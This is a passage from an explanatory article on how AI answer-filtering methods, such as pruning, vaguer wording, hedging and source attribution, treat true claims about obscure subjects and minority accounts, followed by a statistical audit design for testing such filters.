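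A vague claim can also hide a disagreement. "Several people died in the ferry accident" is true whether the toll was nine or twelve, so it would score well and be kept, and readers would never learn that the counts differ. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a method that makes such claims by starting with the most common answer and widening the range. If most sampled answers date Brexit to 2020, the method adds 2019 before it adds 2016, because 2019 is closer, even if more answers gave 2016 than 2019. A minority account that differs sharply from the majority's would be among the last added.

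### Keeping the claim and stating the doubt

Hedging leaves readers a specific claim to look up. It helps only if models hedge the claims that are likely to be wrong, and without special training they seldom do.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked in a clear version and in one that left out a key detail. Without being told to express doubt, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Deleting every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40% (calculated from the reported rates).

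Hedges are more informative when a system prompts for them. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), models gave their own answers separately from what a document said. The table shows how often their own answers were right for each wording they used.

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 80% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 42% | 51% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28% | 30% |
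| No such wording | 59% | 61% |

The order is right for both models, but 67% of Qwen's answers contained no such wording, which left readers with no signal.

The same phrase can also stand for different levels of confidence on different tasks, so a reader who learns what "probably" means in a model's answers about geography can't assume it means the same in its answers about medicine. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistently 13 models repeated the claims they had hedged, across 11 sets of questions. Each model's phrases ranked in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged sentences.

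Developers can match the wording to a confidence score after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that picks hedging phrases to fit the score from a list, then has a model rewrite the answer with them. Language models, not readers, supplied the figures for how much confidence each phrase conveys. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead used people's ratings of hedged answers. A small model trained to express its confidence in words did better on one set of search questions than methods that ask for a number or compare repeated answers. But people differed substantially in how much doubt they thought the same phrase expressed, so even well-chosen wording will mislead some of them.

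Even a number can be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues note that "I think there is an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how often it is right. Stating doubt still seems to help on balance. Liu and Cohan cite evidence that hedging in words, compared with giving numbers, improves people's judgments of a model's credibility and their accuracy when working with AI. Sadi and colleagues cite experiments in which users relied on whatever confidence a model expressed, so omitting a hedge from a wrong answer and adding an unnecessary one to a right answer can both do harm.

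No published study seems to have measured whether hedges fall mostly on true claims about unfamiliar subjects. The earlier invented example had 18 true and 2 false claims about a famous subject and 10 of each about an obscure one. If the system hedged the low-scoring claims instead of deleting them, it would hedge 10% of the true claims about the famous subject and 50% of those about the obscure one. A hedged claim would also have a different chance of being true depending on the subject, about 64% for the famous one and 38% for the obscure one.

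If uncertain claims were hedged instead of deleted, readers would see all ten true claims about the obscure subject, instead of the five that pruning would leave. But they would also see all ten false ones, eight of them hedged. That seems a good trade-off for a claim about a building, but adding "may" to an accusation against a small religious group does little to limit the harm.

### Giving each account with its source

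When sources disagree, a system can report each account and its source. An answer about the ferry accident could attribute the figure of twelve to the news agency and the figure of nine to the three independent counts. Readers then get the less common figure and a reason to believe it.

Attribution needs to be specific, because a reader can weigh conflicting claims only if the answer identifies the source of each. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a model to grade search answers and instructs it to fail "Some sources say yes, others say no". An answer passes if it explains, for example, that a drug is approved according to an approval letter from the US drug regulator but not according to an older health blog.

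*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) gives models written rules for handling documents that seem to disagree. Disagreement alone is not a reason to abstain. The model has to decide whether the documents complement each other, report conflicting opinions or findings, or include misinformation. It may choose the misinformation category only if the documents themselves clearly support calling one claim false or misleading. This keeps the model from dismissing a minority account merely because fewer pages repeat it.

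Current systems are not good at these alternatives. *DuSE-Bench* (2026) tested eleven systems that work from both a conversation and a set of documents. All of them were better at answering than at reporting a conflict, asking for clarification or abstaining. One of them, Joint-RAG, answered in 64% to 88% of the tasks that called for one of those other responses. Even when the content of its answers was correct, it rarely identified the supporting documents. Its attributions to documents scored an average of 4.3% on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy.

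A system that reports every account can also give too much weight to a weak one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines *false balance* as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. It cites research suggesting that a false position can sway an audience even when presented with a fact-check.

Tests that reward completeness could encourage false balance. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) describes a set of questions whose source texts disagree. For "Do greenhouse gases increase Earth's temperature?", it lists both "Yes" and "No" as answers. This is a fair test of whether a model detects conflicts in the texts it receives, but a developer who used such questions to train a chatbot would reward it for offering climate denial as an equal alternative.

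A model can also make weak accounts look strong when it writes them up. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) supplied a custom chatbot with papers from viXra, an archive that hosts much fringe science. The chatbot's answers were fluent and detailed, and the researchers saw no reason to think non-specialists would find them unconvincing.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not resort to false balance when users expressed doubt about established science. For some models, this robustness seemed accidental and did not carry over to other topics or later turns of the conversation.

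An answer can avoid false balance without deleting the minority view if it describes the evidence for each view and how widely each is accepted. In the 1920s, a good answer would have said that most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, and that Alfred Wegener defended it with matching fossils and coastlines. This takes more words than pruning, and it needs sources that the system can find and name, though there may be only one for a subject like Wilson.

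### Checking a filter before release

Whichever method a developer chooses, an audit can show whether the method keeps fewer true claims about some subjects than about others. The audit compares groups that are as similar as possible except in one respect.

| What varies | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| Popularity | Subjects with many Wikidata statements, subjects with few, and subjects from local archives with no entry at all |
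| Language | The same subjects in English and in a language with little training text, with questions from native speakers |
| Date | Events from years before the training cutoff and from the months just before it |
| Standing of the account or view | For disputed facts that a primary record settles, true accounts that most sources give and true accounts that few give; for opinions, attributed majority and minority views |

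The popularity groups could follow *Beyond Questions* (2026), which sampled 200 subjects from each of three bands: fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. Before sampling, the lowest band contained 62% of the subjects and the highest 5%, so a simple random sample would have included few famous ones.

The audit then has five steps:

1. Generate answers with the filter turned off, and save the drafts.
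2. Split the drafts into claims. Have people who can't see the scores label each claim true, false or unverifiable, using primary records and local-language sources where they exist.
3. Run the filter at the threshold planned for release.
4. For each group, calculate retention of true claims, the remaining error rate, and the share of answers that are not empty.
5. Compare these results with the drafts' own error rates and their number of true claims per answer.

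Comparing the filtered answers with their drafts separates the filter's effect from the model's. If drafts about obscure subjects contain 5 true claims on average and drafts about famous ones contain 20, a filter that keeps 80% of each is unbiased, but readers still get 4 claims about an obscure subject and 16 about a famous one. Retrieving more material might narrow that gap, but changing the filter's threshold would not.

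The number of claims to label depends on the smallest gap that the audit must detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between retention rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap:

**True claims needed per group** = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a gap between 70% and 60% retention takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 true claims in each group. A gap between 90% and 80% takes about 196, and one between 55% and 45% takes about 389. A developer who doesn't know the rates in advance should plan for about 400 in each group.

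That figure assumes that every claim is independent, but claims from the same answer tend to survive or disappear together. As *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns, treating related observations as independent makes results look more certain than they are. A standard correction multiplies the sample by:

**Correction for claims from the same answer** = 1 + (true claims per answer − 1) × correlation between them

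With ten true claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the correction is 2.8, so the audit needs about 990 true claims per group, from about 100 answers. If half of the claims about obscure subjects are false, people would have to label nearly 2,000 claims for that group alone. Taking three true claims at random from each answer would reduce the number needed to about 490 but would require about 165 answers.

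Testing four kinds of gap also increases the risk of a false alarm. Splitting the 5% risk equally among the four tests raises the basic requirement from 353 to about 500 true claims per group, before the correction for related claims.

Comparing two filters on the same drafts takes far fewer labels than comparing them on different drafts, because each claim serves as its own control. If a lower threshold keeps everything the old one kept plus another 10% of the true claims, about 80 independent true claims would be enough to detect the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons between models. Once the drafts are labeled, a developer can test deletion, vaguer wording and hedging on the same claims with little extra work.

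Vaguer claims need an additional check because they can be true but almost uninformative. The auditors could remove the subject's name from the draft and edited versions of a biography and ask readers to pick the subject from ten people in the same profession. If readers could identify Wilson from the draft but not from the edited version, the edit removed what was distinctive about her.
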